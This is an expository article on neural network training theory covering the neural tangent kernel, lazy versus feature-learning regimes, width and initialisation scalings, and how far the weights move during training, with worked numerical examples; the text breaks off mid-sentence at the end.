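# How far training moves a neural network and how well it generalises: the neural tangent kernel, lazy training and feature learning

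## What is the neural tangent kernel, and what does it say about training?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output f(x; θ), where θ is the list of all the weights. The simplest kind, the fully connected network, is arranged in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the results, usually with a constant called the bias (counted here as another weight), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function called the activation. A common activation is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

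The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The width, m, is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and the depth, L, is the number of layers of weights. A two-layer network therefore has one hidden layer, with one set of weights leading into it and another leading out. Conventions vary, and Hanin (2026), in *Neural Networks*, a primer for mathematicians, calls this a one layer network.

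Training starts from random weights θ₀ and a set of n examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ. A loss function measures how badly the network fits them. Most of the theory below uses the squared loss:

Loss(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction of steepest decrease, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇Loss(θₖ), where the learning rate η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from one example or a small random batch, which takes less computation but makes the steps noisier. Gradient flow idealises gradient descent by making the steps infinitely small, so the weights follow a smooth curve, dθ/dt = −∇Loss(θ). Theorists like it because calculus applies directly.

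Training error is the network's error on the n training examples, and test error is its expected error on new ones. A network generalises well when its test error is low. Good generalisation is hard to explain because large networks often have far more weights than training examples. Infinitely many settings of the weights then fit the training data perfectly, and some of them have very high test error. The setting that training reaches depends on where the weights start and how they move.

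### Following the outputs instead of the weights

The loss is a complicated function of the weights but a very simple function of the outputs. So it pays to ask how the outputs move during training. For small changes in the weights, calculus gives a first-order approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It has one entry per weight, which measures how much the output would change if that weight moved a little. The right-hand side is linear in the weights but still non-linear in the input x.

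Stack the gradients for the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix J, with n rows and one column per weight. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) on the training set is the n × n matrix

K = JJᵀ

and its entry for two inputs x and x′ is the inner product K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ). The entry is large and positive when the same changes in the weights would raise both outputs. In that sense the kernel measures similarity as the network currently treats the inputs, which can differ a good deal from how similar they look.

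A two-layer ReLU network makes this concrete. Let its output be f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x), fix each output weight aⱼ at +1 or −1, and train only the hidden weights wⱼ. Working out the gradients gives

K(x, x′) = (x · x′) × (the fraction of hidden neurons active on both inputs)

where a neuron is active if its weighted sum is positive. With random Gaussian weights and a very wide layer, that fraction settles at (π − φ)/2π, φ being the angle between the two inputs. The randomness averages out.

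Now for the training equation. Write u for the list of the network's n outputs on the training inputs, and y for the list of targets. Under squared loss the gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(u − y), so gradient flow moves the weights by

dθ/dt = −Jᵀ(u − y)

and the chain rule gives the motion of the outputs:

du/dt = J dθ/dt = −K(u − y)

This is exact if K is computed from the current weights, but K then changes during training. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the kernel in three lines and lists three reasons it looks hopeless to work with: it involves a sum over every parameter (trillions in the strongest models), it changes over time, and it is random because the initial weights are random.

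If K stayed fixed, though, the equation would have an exact solution, u(t) − y = e^(−Kt)(u(0) − y). The matrix K has n eigenvectors, each a pattern of errors across the training set, and the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training error goes to zero, even though the loss may be non-convex as a function of the weights. Some patterns can shrink much faster than others. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), the paper that introduced the NTK, reports leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078 on 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. An error along the second pattern therefore takes about 42 times as long to decay as one along the first. The paper gives this difference in speed as a reason to stop training early, because the slow patterns are often the noisy ones.

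### Kernel regression and the size of a function

A fixed K would also settle what the network does on new inputs. Kernel regression is an older method that predicts by similarity. To make a prediction at x it adds up the kernel's values K(x, xᵢ) over the training examples, each with a coefficient cᵢ, and it chooses the coefficients so that the formula reproduces the training targets. With a frozen NTK and squared loss, a network after full training computes

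f(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with c = K⁻¹(y − u(0))

which is kernel regression applied to whatever the initial network got wrong. The random function f(x; θ₀) leaves some trace in the predictions away from the training data.

Each kernel has a norm, called the RKHS norm, that measures the size of a function. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions the kernel can express. In a model that adds up fixed features of the input, each multiplied by a coefficient, several lists of coefficients may produce the same function. The RKHS norm is the smallest Euclidean length among those lists. A function has a small norm if the features can express it with small coefficients, and a large norm if they can express it only with large coefficients whose terms nearly cancel.

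For the NTK, the features are the entries of the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), and the coefficients are the weight changes θ − θ₀. Hanin shows that gradient descent on a linear model, with small enough steps, ends at the closest weights to its starting point that fit the data, because the gradient never points in a direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged. So as long as the kernel stays frozen, the straight-line distance the weights have moved equals the RKHS norm of the change in the function the network computes.

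### What width does

The analysis above depends on K staying fixed, and Jacot and colleagues proved that it does in infinitely wide networks. They studied fully connected networks of any fixed depth, with random Gaussian weights and scaling factors of 1/√m between layers, like the one in the example above. They first proved that, before training, the random kernel converges to a deterministic one as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. This deterministic kernel depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights, and a layer-by-layer formula computes it. They then proved that, in the same limit, the kernel keeps its initial value during training over any fixed stretch of time, provided the total training signal stays bounded, as it does for squared loss.

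The proofs take the layers to infinite width one after another, which doesn't happen in any real network. The second proof also requires an activation function with a bounded second derivative. That excludes the ReLU, although the paper's experiments use it and the authors thought the smoothness condition unnecessary. In one experiment, they trained networks with four layers of weights for 200 steps. The kernel visibly inflated at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000.

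Real networks have finite width, so the next question was how well the infinite-width approximation describes them. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, compared a network with its first-order approximation, trained in the same way from the same starting weights. For squared loss, a learning rate below an explicit threshold and a limiting kernel with only positive eigenvalues, they proved that, with high probability, the two outputs stay within a constant times 1/√m of each other throughout training, where m is the width of the hidden layers. Quadrupling the width of all the hidden layers together therefore halves the bound on the gap.

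Their experiments went beyond the theorem. They used SGD with momentum to train a wide residual network (an image classifier whose layers have shortcut connections) with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The network's outputs and accuracy stayed close to those of its linear approximation. The mismatch grew with the size of the dataset, so larger datasets need wider networks to keep the approximation close. They also warned that some layers of modern networks may operate far from this linear regime.

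Whether the kernel stays nearly constant also depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the network grows more confident, so with ordinary labels the outputs grow towards infinity and the weights eventually leave the region where the linear approximation holds. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that the kernel stays nearly constant if training penalises moving away from the initial weights, or if the targets give every class some positive probability, as softened labels do.

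### Why the kernel freezes

The usual explanation is a counting argument. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two-layer network has a single input of size one, so that each of the m hidden neurons has one trainable weight. Because of the factor 1/√m, moving one of those weights by δ changes the output by about δ/√m. If m = 10,000 and every weight moves by 0.01 in the helpful direction, each contributes about 0.01/100 = 0.0001 to the output. Together they change it by about 1, which is enough to fit a typical target. With a million neurons, each weight needs to move only 0.001. Lee and colleagues likewise describe the weights as changing the output collectively.

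Each hidden neuron's weight started at about size one and has shifted by a hundredth or a thousandth of that, so the neuron responds to inputs almost exactly as before. Its contribution to the kernel barely changes, and since the kernel is an average over neurons, the kernel barely changes either.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, objected to one part of this explanation. Each weight moves very little, but the distance the weights move as a whole does not shrink with width. In the example, the straight-line distance from start to finish is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, and for a million neurons it is √(1,000,000 × 0.001²), which is also 1. Width instead reduces the curvature of the output as a function of the weights. The error of a first-order approximation depends on the square of the distance times the size of the second derivatives. Liu and colleagues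 proved that for standard wide networks those second derivatives (measured by the largest absolute eigenvalue of their matrix) fall off like 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, while the gradient keeps its size. A wide network is therefore nearly linear in its weights throughout a ball of any fixed radius.

They also showed that a kernel is exactly constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights, and they gave cases where making a network very wide does not make its kernel constant. Applying a non-linear function to the final output prevents constancy, and inserting one narrow layer between the wide ones usually does too. In such networks, the kernel may change substantially even though every weight moves very little, so small weight movements alone do not prove that a network is behaving like a kernel method.

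A drawback of the frozen kernel, according to *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, is that nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the outcome, since only the initial kernel enters the equations. The hidden neurons never adapt to the data. Theorists call this the lazy regime. In the adaptive regime, also called the rich or feature-learning regime, the kernel and the hidden features change substantially during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey of the field by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), reports that linearised networks predict test error accurately in their own setting but often overestimate how much data a real network needs.

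### Distance, path length and path norm

There are two natural ways to measure how far the weights travel. The distance from initialisation compares only the two ends of the journey. After T steps it is

distance = ‖θ_T − θ₀‖

where the bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. The path length counts every step along the way. Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019), in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, study it in both its forms, a sum for gradient descent and an integral for gradient flow:

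path length = Σₖ ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖ or ∫ ‖dθ/dt‖ dt

A model with two weights that starts at (0, 0), steps to (3, 0) and then steps to (3, 4) has a path length of 3 + 4 = 7 and a distance from initialisation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the second step had returned to the start, the path length would have been 6 and the distance zero. Path length is always at least as large as distance, and noisy training tends to widen the gap because SGD's random back-and-forth movements add to the path length but largely cancel out in the distance.

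For a linear model under squared loss, path length stays close to distance. Gupta and colleagues proved that when the loss is quadratic, gradient descent with suitable steps and gradient flow both have a path length of at most a constant times √(log κ) times the distance to the nearest minimum, where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest non-zero one. The factor √(log κ) grows very slowly and is only about 3.7 when κ is one million. So in the lazy regime, without SGD noise, the choice of measure makes little difference. For convex losses in general, their best upper bound on the ratio of path length to distance grows faster than exponentially with the number of weights.

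The path norm is calculated from the routes through a network, each of which runs from an input through one neuron in each layer to the output. For each route, one multiplies together the weights along it, and the most common version of the path norm adds up the absolute values of these products. Unlike path length, it depends only on the network's current weights, not on where they started or how they moved. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended it to networks with biases, pooling and shortcut connections. They stress that the path norm, unlike distance, is unaffected by rescaling. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the function. For example, if a neuron has one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 3, rescaling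 them to 20 and 0.3 leaves the path norm at 6 but moves the weights a distance of about 18.

That example shows why distance should be interpreted cautiously, since parameters that give the same function can be near the starting point or far from it. Distance may still matter, though. *Generalization in Deep Networks* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) reported experiments in which SGD implicitly limited the distance from initialisation, and proposed this as part of the reason that test error does not worsen as networks gain parameters. It left open why SGD does so, and whether a short distance is enough to explain good performance on new data. In the lazy regime the question is at least well posed, because distance there equals the size of the learned function. Once the features change, the two are no longer equal, and it is no longer obvious what a long or short distance means.

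## What decides whether training is lazy or adaptive?

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) argued that the cause is the scale of the model's output rather than the network's width. Width had looked like the cause because Jacot and colleagues froze the kernel by making the network infinitely wide. But any model whose output depends smoothly on its parameters, whether or not it is a wide neural network, will train almost exactly like its first-order approximation if its output starts close to zero and is multiplied by a large enough number. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach named this behaviour lazy training.

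The lazy regime is also called the kernel, linearised or NTK regime. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) also uses the name "active" for the adaptive regime. Most authors treat the names for each regime as interchangeable, although the adaptive regime has no settled definition. Simon and colleagues report agreement only that the hidden activations on a given input must change during training.

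### Multiplying the output

A model with one weight, θ, and output f = α(θ² − 1) shows the effect. Training starts at θ = 1, where the output is zero, and ends when the output reaches the target of 1, at θ = √(1 + 1/α). The gradient of the output is 2αθ, so it changes by the same percentage as the weight. The first-order approximation, 2α(θ − 1), would reach the target at θ = 1 + 1/(2α).

| α | Final weight | Final weight of the linear approximation | Change in the gradient | Change in the kernel |
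|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 1.500 | 41% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.049 | 1.050 | 4.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 0.5% | 1% |

With α = 100, the weight moves so little that the curve θ² is nearly straight over that range. The kernel, which here is the square of the gradient, hardly changes, so the model is lazy even though it has only one parameter.

The learning rate has to shrink as α grows. The kernel contains a factor α², so at a fixed learning rate the output would move α² times as fast and the steps would overshoot. Chizat and colleagues therefore divide the loss by α², which has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by α².

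Their general criterion compares two fractions over one small step of gradient descent: the fraction by which the loss falls, and the fraction by which the gradient of the output changes. Training is lazy if the loss falls by a much larger fraction. For squared loss and a model αh with target y, this holds when

κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖second derivative of h‖ / ‖first derivative of h‖²

is much smaller than 1. In the example both derivatives of h = θ² − 1 equal 2 at the start, so κ = 1/(2α), or 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.005 for α = 100. These are close to the actual changes in the gradient, 0.41 and 0.005. A small κ guarantees laziness, but training can be lazy without it.

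The output has to start near zero to keep the middle factor, the initial distance from the target, small. Without the −1, the model would be f = αθ². With α = 100, its output would start at 100, and the weight would have to fall from 1 to 0.1 to reach the target, shrinking the gradient by 90%. Chizat and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by subtracting the initial output, or by pairing each neuron with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign.

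They also proved how quickly the approximation improves as α grows. If the output starts at zero, then over any fixed training time, both the distance the weights move and the gap between the network's output and the linearised model's are at most proportional to 1/α. For squared loss, their bound also grows with the square of the number of steps, so training for ten times as many steps requires an α a hundred times larger to keep the same bound. Under stronger conditions, including enough parameters to fit any small change in the training outputs, the 1/α bound holds for all time.

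In their experiments with two-layer networks, a "student" with 50 hidden neurons was trained to imitate a "teacher" with three, using 1,000 examples with 100-dimensional inputs. They increased the size of the random initial weights instead of α, which has a similar effect. The test loss rose with the size of the initial weights and levelled off at exactly the linearised model's test loss. A smaller version with two-dimensional inputs shows why. The student's neurons turned towards the teacher's three directions when the initial weights were small and barely moved when they were large, yet both students fitted the training data almost perfectly. Simon and colleagues repeated this at a fixed width of 200 and changed only the output multiplier. The neurons grew and clustered around the teacher's directions with a multiplier of 0.1, but hardly moved with a multiplier of 30.

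For convolutional networks, which process images with small sliding filters, Chizat and colleagues raised α from 1 to ten million on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. As α grew, the accuracy of a standard network called VGG-11 dropped and then reached a plateau. Over the same range, more and more of its ReLU neurons ended training active on exactly the inputs that had activated them at the start. They then widened two architectures and compared ordinary with lazy training:

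| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8 times as wide | ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, 8 times as wide | lazy (α = 10⁷) | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, 7 times as wide | ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, 7 times as wide | lazy (α = 10⁷) | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did not fit their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned linear model, in which some patterns of error shrink extremely slowly. Part of the gap is probably due to this slow fitting, and the rest to the lack of new features.

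### Why a wide network need not be lazy

In the earlier counting example, with 10,000 hidden neurons and an output factor of 1/√m, each weight had to move by only about 0.01 to change the output by 1. If the factor is 1/m instead, moving one weight by δ changes the output by δ/10,000, and moving all of them changes it by δ. Each weight must therefore move by about 1, however many neurons there are. This changes every neuron substantially, because the weights started at about size one. The straight-line distance between the initial and final weights is now √m, or 100 in this example, compared with 1 before.

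Theorists call the 1/m version the mean-field scaling because, in the limit of infinite width, a probability distribution over neurons can describe the network without tracking each neuron individually. Each weight's gradient is √m times smaller than under the 1/√m scaling, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to m to keep the output changing at the same rate.

The criterion κ gives the same answer. For a two-layer network with random initial weights and an output factor s(m), Chizat and colleagues showed that κ is on average at most of the order of

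1/√m + 1/(m · s(m))

With the NTK scaling, s(m) = 1/√m, both terms shrink as the network widens, so training becomes lazy. With the mean-field scaling, s(m) = 1/m, the second term stays at 1. The mean-field network is the NTK network with its output multiplied by α = 1/√m, and the decrease in α cancels the effect of the growing width.

In *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, Nakamuta and Teramae (2026) studied a solvable model with an explicit threshold. The model is an infinitely wide two-layer network without activation functions, whose output carries the factor 1/(γ₀m) for an adjustable constant γ₀. If all the initial weights have variance one, training is lazy when γ₀ is far below √3/θ₀, where θ₀ is the strength of the target's strongest component. A much larger γ₀ gives feature learning at the same infinite width. A stronger target lowers the threshold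 and makes the same network less lazy, because the weights have to move further to produce it.

### Classifying the infinite-width limits

The 1/√m and 1/m scalings are two of many choices, because one can scale the initial weights, multipliers and learning rate of every layer by different powers of the width. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classified all such choices for fully connected networks of any depth trained by SGD. They excluded unstable choices, where the activations or outputs blow up as width grows, and trivial ones, where the function never changes. They proved that under every remaining choice, in the infinite-width limit, either the features in the last hidden layer change by an amount that does not vanish with width, or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both.

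| Scaling | Initial output weights, including any multiplier | Learning rate | Change in each last-layer feature | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 1/√m | constant | 1/√m | fixed kernel |
| Standard | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/√m | fixed kernel |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | 1/m | m | constant | feature learning |
| μP (any depth) | 1/m | constant, with multipliers on the first and last layers | constant | feature learning |

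This "dynamical dichotomy" requires assumptions beyond the definitions. For example, a network with one hidden layer and no activation function is linear in its first-layer weights. If only those weights are trained, its kernel stays fixed but its hidden features change. Yang and Hu's proof rules out such cases by assuming a tanh activation or a smooth approximation of the ReLU. The proof also holds the number of training steps fixed as the width grows, so it does not establish what happens if wider networks train for longer. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the result to optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. For these optimisers, a non-linear counterpart called the "operator regime" replaces the fixed-kernel limit.

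μP, the maximal update parametrisation, was Yang and Hu's own proposal. It starts the output weights at size 1/m and adjusts the layers' effective learning rates so that every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up. With one hidden layer it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. The standard scaling, the default in the software library PyTorch, needs a learning rate that shrinks like 1/m, and its limit is a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu stress that this concerns the limit only, since real networks with default settings do learn features.

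Pretraining teaches a network features on one task for use on another. It achieves nothing in a fixed-kernel limit, because the last-layer features stay as they were at random initialisation. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from text. In the NTK limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit the cities separated from the states.

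Their theorem also implies that every feature-learning limit starts with an output of exactly zero, while Chizat and colleagues need an output near zero to make training lazy. The two results are compatible because the output can start at zero in either regime. Whether training is lazy or adaptive depends on how far the weights must then move to produce the target.

### A single richness scale

Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, a tutorial, reaches much the same picture by counting constraints. The model is a three-layer network without activation functions, with nine quantities to choose: an initial weight size and a gradient multiplier for each layer, and the size of each layer's update. Karkada asks for three things. The output should change at a rate that doesn't depend on width, every layer's change should help to lower the loss, and no layer's weights should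 be effectively frozen. These amount to six constraints. Keeping the two hidden layers' activations at a sensible size uses up two more degrees of freedom, and a single one remains. It is the size of the change in a hidden layer, taken as a vector of m activations:

‖Δh‖ ∝ m^r, with 0 ≤ r ≤ 1/2

Karkada calls r the richness. The vector h itself has length about √m, so a single step of training changes the hidden layer by a fraction of about m^(r − 1/2). The second-order term that the linear approximation leaves out has size m^(2r − 1). At a width of 10,000, leaving out constant factors, this gives:

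| Richness r | Relative change in the hidden layer | Size of the neglected term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (NTK) | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 1/4 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 1/2 (μP) | about 100% | about 1 |

Below r = 0 the initial outputs grow without bound as the network widens, and above r = 1/2 the updates magnify the gradients until training becomes unstable. As the width goes to infinity, the change in the hidden layer vanishes for every r below 1/2, so μP, at r = 1/2, is the only point on the scale that avoids lazy training, which is Yang and Hu's dichotomy. At any finite width the behaviour varies smoothly between r = 0 and r = 1/2.

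The richness scale is also related to Chizat and colleagues' multiplier. Dividing the output of an NTK-scaled network by γ = m^r and multiplying the learning rate by γ² exactly reproduces training at richness r. Karkada therefore warns that an experimenter who fixes γ and then widens the network also changes its richness, and may attribute to width an effect that comes from r. The derivation is not rigorous and describes only the first steps of training, but Karkada's tests on a small convolutional network agree with it.

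### The size of the initial weights

In a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every initial weight by λ has the same effect on laziness as multiplying the output by λ^L. Doubling the initial weights of a five-layer network therefore multiplies its output by 32. Woodworth and colleagues worked out how the scale of the initial weights affects the learned function in a diagonal linear network, a model simple enough to solve. It computes β · x, where each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². The model can represent only linear functions of x, but it is non-linear in its weights. Every weight starts at the same size σ, so the initial output is zero.

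They proved that if gradient flow fits the data, it ends at the perfect fit that minimises an explicit function of the coefficients. When σ is large, this function approaches the sum of the squared coefficients, which is what a kernel method would minimise here. When σ is small, it approaches the sum of their absolute values, the ℓ1 norm, which favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. No kernel has the ℓ1 norm as its RKHS norm, so no fixed kernel could reproduce this preference.

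Their formula makes small cases easy to compute. With one training example, x = (2, 1), and target 2, any β with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits the data.

| Initial weight size σ | Learned coefficients |
|---|---|
| very large | (0.80, 0.40) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.39) |
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.10) |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) |
| approaching 0 | (1, 0) |

This happens because each weight changes at a rate proportional to its size, so it grows exponentially. Tiny weights need many doublings before they matter, and in that time the coefficient on the larger input becomes much larger than the other.

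In the lazy regime, gradient flow ends at the nearest weights that fit the data. Woodworth and colleagues showed that in this model it can end elsewhere when training is not lazy. In the example with σ = 0.1, the nearest weights that fit the data have coefficients (0.986, 0.028), while gradient flow ends at (0.952, 0.097). The two agree when σ is very large or very small but differ in between.

Width also matters, but only in combination with scale. Woodworth and colleagues also studied a model that multiplies two matrices, whose inner dimension k serves as the width. For a solvable class of such problems, the regime depends on the size of the initial product times √k. When k = 10,000, an initial size of 0.1 gives 10, which is on the lazy side, and an initial size of 0.001 gives 0.1, which is on the rich side. Widening the model can therefore make it lazy even if its initial output shrinks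 towards zero, as long as the output shrinks slowly enough.

Experiments showed a similar transition in ordinary networks. A two-layer ReLU network with 5,000 hidden neurons had a test error of about 1.4% on the MNIST digits when its initial weights were at most twice the usual size, and about 2.4% when they were at least fifty times that size. It fitted the training data perfectly in both cases. The usual size was close to the edge of the kernel regime.

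### Imbalance between layers

Two networks can compute the same function at the start, with the same output scale, and still train in different regimes. The simplest case has one hidden neuron and no activation function, f(x) = a(w · x), with an output weight a and a vector w of input weights. Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = a²(x · x′) + (w · x)(w · x′)

Gradient flow with equal learning rates keeps the difference δ = a² − ‖w‖² constant, because a² and ‖w‖² change at the same rate. Suppose w already points in the right direction and the product a‖w‖ has to grow from 0.1 to 1. If the layers start balanced, at a = ‖w‖ = 0.316, both end at 1 and the kernel grows tenfold. If they start at a = 10 and ‖w‖ = 0.01, then ‖w‖ rises to 0.1 while a reaches only 10.0005, and the kernel hardly changes.

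*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) combines the scale of the initialisation and the imbalance between layers in one formula for diagonal linear networks. Whether training is lazy or adaptive depends on the scale divided by 1 − s², where the imbalance s runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for balanced layers. At a scale of 0.01, this ratio is 0.01 when the layers are balanced but about 5 when s = 0.999, so a strong imbalance can make training lazy even when the initialisation is very small.

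Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, found that the direction of the imbalance matters too. They solved the one-neuron model exactly, calling a start "upstream" if it makes the earlier layer learn faster (δ > 0) and "downstream" if it makes the later layer learn faster (δ < 0). In this model, a strongly upstream start is lazy. A strongly downstream start is lazy at first, while the later-layer weight *a* adjusts to fit the data as well as the current direction of the earlier-layer weights *w* allows. Then *w* slowly turns towards the right direction, and the kernel changes.

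With a ReLU, the upstream case has the opposite result. A neuron with a large output weight and tiny input weights can reverse direction with almost no movement. If its input weight vector w has length 0.01, a shift of 0.02 is enough. Turning changes which inputs activate the neuron, and so changes the kernel. Kunin and colleagues observed this in two-layer ReLU networks with small upstream initialisations, where the activation patterns changed a great deal although the weights moved only a short distance. Liu and colleagues had already shown that small movements of individual weights do not guarantee a constant kernel. Here, the whole weight vector can stay close to its starting point while the features change quickly.

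The effect carried over to some larger models. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, Kunin and colleagues shrank the initial embedding weights, which make up under 6% of the parameters. This considerably shortened grokking, the long delay between memorising the training examples and generalising to new ones. Their theory covers only gradient flow in linear and shallow networks. Finite steps and the noise of SGD both break the conservation of δ.

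Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the exact solutions to two-layer linear networks with many inputs and outputs. In these networks the imbalance is a matrix, W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, which gradient flow preserves. They assumed that this matrix starts as a multiple λ of the identity, that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the hidden layer is as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. Under these assumptions, they derived the output, the hidden representation and the kernel at every moment of training, for any λ. They also proved that a common way of drawing random initial weights approximately satisfies the first assumption in very wide networks. The regime depends on the network's shape as well. Kunin and colleagues showed that, for hidden layers of intermediate width, a linear network that narrows from input to output is lazy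 when strongly upstream, while one that widens is lazy when strongly downstream.

### A continuum

All these controls are continuous, and in a finite network so is their effect. Kunin and colleagues accordingly describe lazy and rich learning as a spectrum, and measure a network's place on it by the kernel distance

S = 1 − ⟨K₀, K_t⟩ / (‖K₀‖ ‖K_t‖)

where K₀ and K_t are the kernel matrices at the start and at time t, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of their entries. A value near 0 means lazy, and values well above 0 mean rich. The measure ignores changes in overall size, so a kernel that doubles everywhere scores zero, even though the network then learns twice as fast and its linear approximation has failed. Different measures can thus place the same network at different points.

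Intermediate cases exist even at infinite width, because Yang and Hu's dichotomy concerns powers of the width, not constant factors. In Nakamuta and Teramae's model, the constant γ₀ can take any positive value, and the amount of feature learning varies smoothly with it. Experimenters now often vary richness deliberately. For example, *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) compares how well networks with different values of such a parameter judge whether two symbols are the same. The NTK is the limit as the parameter goes to zero.

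A single network can also be lazy in some respects and adaptive in others. In Nakamuta and Teramae's solution, training reshapes the hidden representation along the strong components of the target, but the representation stays close to its initial form along the weakest components, even after the network has learned them. The regime can also change during training, as it does after a downstream start. Several researchers have proposed that grokking is such a transition, in which the network first memorises its training data lazily and only later learns the features that generalise.

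## How far do the weights travel when training is lazy?

At the lazy end of this range, the distance the weights travel has an exact formula. Let J be the matrix of gradients at the start of training and K = JJᵀ the kernel matrix, as before, and let f₀ be the list of the network's initial outputs on the n training inputs. Suppose that K stays fixed and that all its eigenvalues are positive. Under squared loss, the errors at time t are then e^(−Kt)(f₀ − y), and the weights move at a rate of −Jᵀ times those errors. Adding up the movement from the start to time t gives

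θ(t) − θ₀ = JᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))(y − f₀)

where I is the identity matrix. The exponential dies away as training continues, which leaves the end point:

θ∞ − θ₀ = JᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀)

The squared distance is this vector's inner product with itself. A factor JJᵀ = K appears in the middle and cancels one of the two inverses:

distance² = (y − f₀)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀)

With a single training example, this reduces to distance = |y − f₀| / ‖∇f‖, the initial error divided by the slope. Everything on the right-hand side can be computed before training starts, so the formula predicts the distance in advance. If the model's output starts at zero, multiplying the output by α multiplies K by α², so the distance shrinks like 1/α, in agreement with Chizat and colleagues' result.

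Hanin showed that, of all the weights that fit the data in the linearised model, these are the closest to the start. The formula gives a short proof. Any change in the weights that fits the data differs from the gradient-flow solution by some vector v with Jv = 0, since both produce the same outputs. The gradient-flow solution has the form Jᵀc, so its inner product with v is c · Jv = 0 and the two are perpendicular. By Pythagoras's theorem, adding any nonzero v therefore makes the change longer.

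### The movement of each neuron

In the earlier counting argument, each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√m while the total distance stays the same. The training equation turns this into a bound for each neuron. In the two-layer ReLU network with output factor 1/√m and output weights fixed at ±1, the input weights wⱼ of one hidden neuron follow

dwⱼ/dt = −(aⱼ/√m) Σᵢ (uᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where the sum covers the examples on which the neuron is active. If the inputs have length one, the neuron's speed is at most √(n/m) times the size of the error vector, which decays at least as fast as e^(−λ_min t), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K. Adding up the movement over all of training gives

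‖wⱼ(∞) − wⱼ(0)‖ ≤ √(n/m) · ‖y − f₀‖ / λ_min

This calculation assumed a fixed kernel, and proofs that wide networks are lazy have to justify that assumption. Their argument is that as long as the neurons have moved little, K is close to its initial value, so its smallest eigenvalue stays positive, the errors keep shrinking, and the neurons continue to move little. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) states a theorem of this type in a formal language for computer-checked proofs. The main condition is that the largest possible movement is too small to reduce the kernel's eigenvalues by half of a lower bound on their initial values. Under this condition, gradient flow exists for all time and the weights stay within a distance of 1 of their starting point.

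### The shape of the path

To each eigenvector of K, or pattern of errors, there corresponds a direction in weight space, and these directions are perpendicular to one another. Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues (2023), in *Speed Limits for Deep Learning*, derived the motion along each of them. For a pattern with eigenvalue λ and initial error r, the weights have moved by time t a distance of

(r/√λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

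A small eigenvalue therefore has two effects: the weights have to travel further to remove the same error, and they take longer to do it. The movement along each direction slows down but never reverses. The path as a whole still bends, because the fast directions finish early and the slow ones continue. Its length is the speed added up over time:

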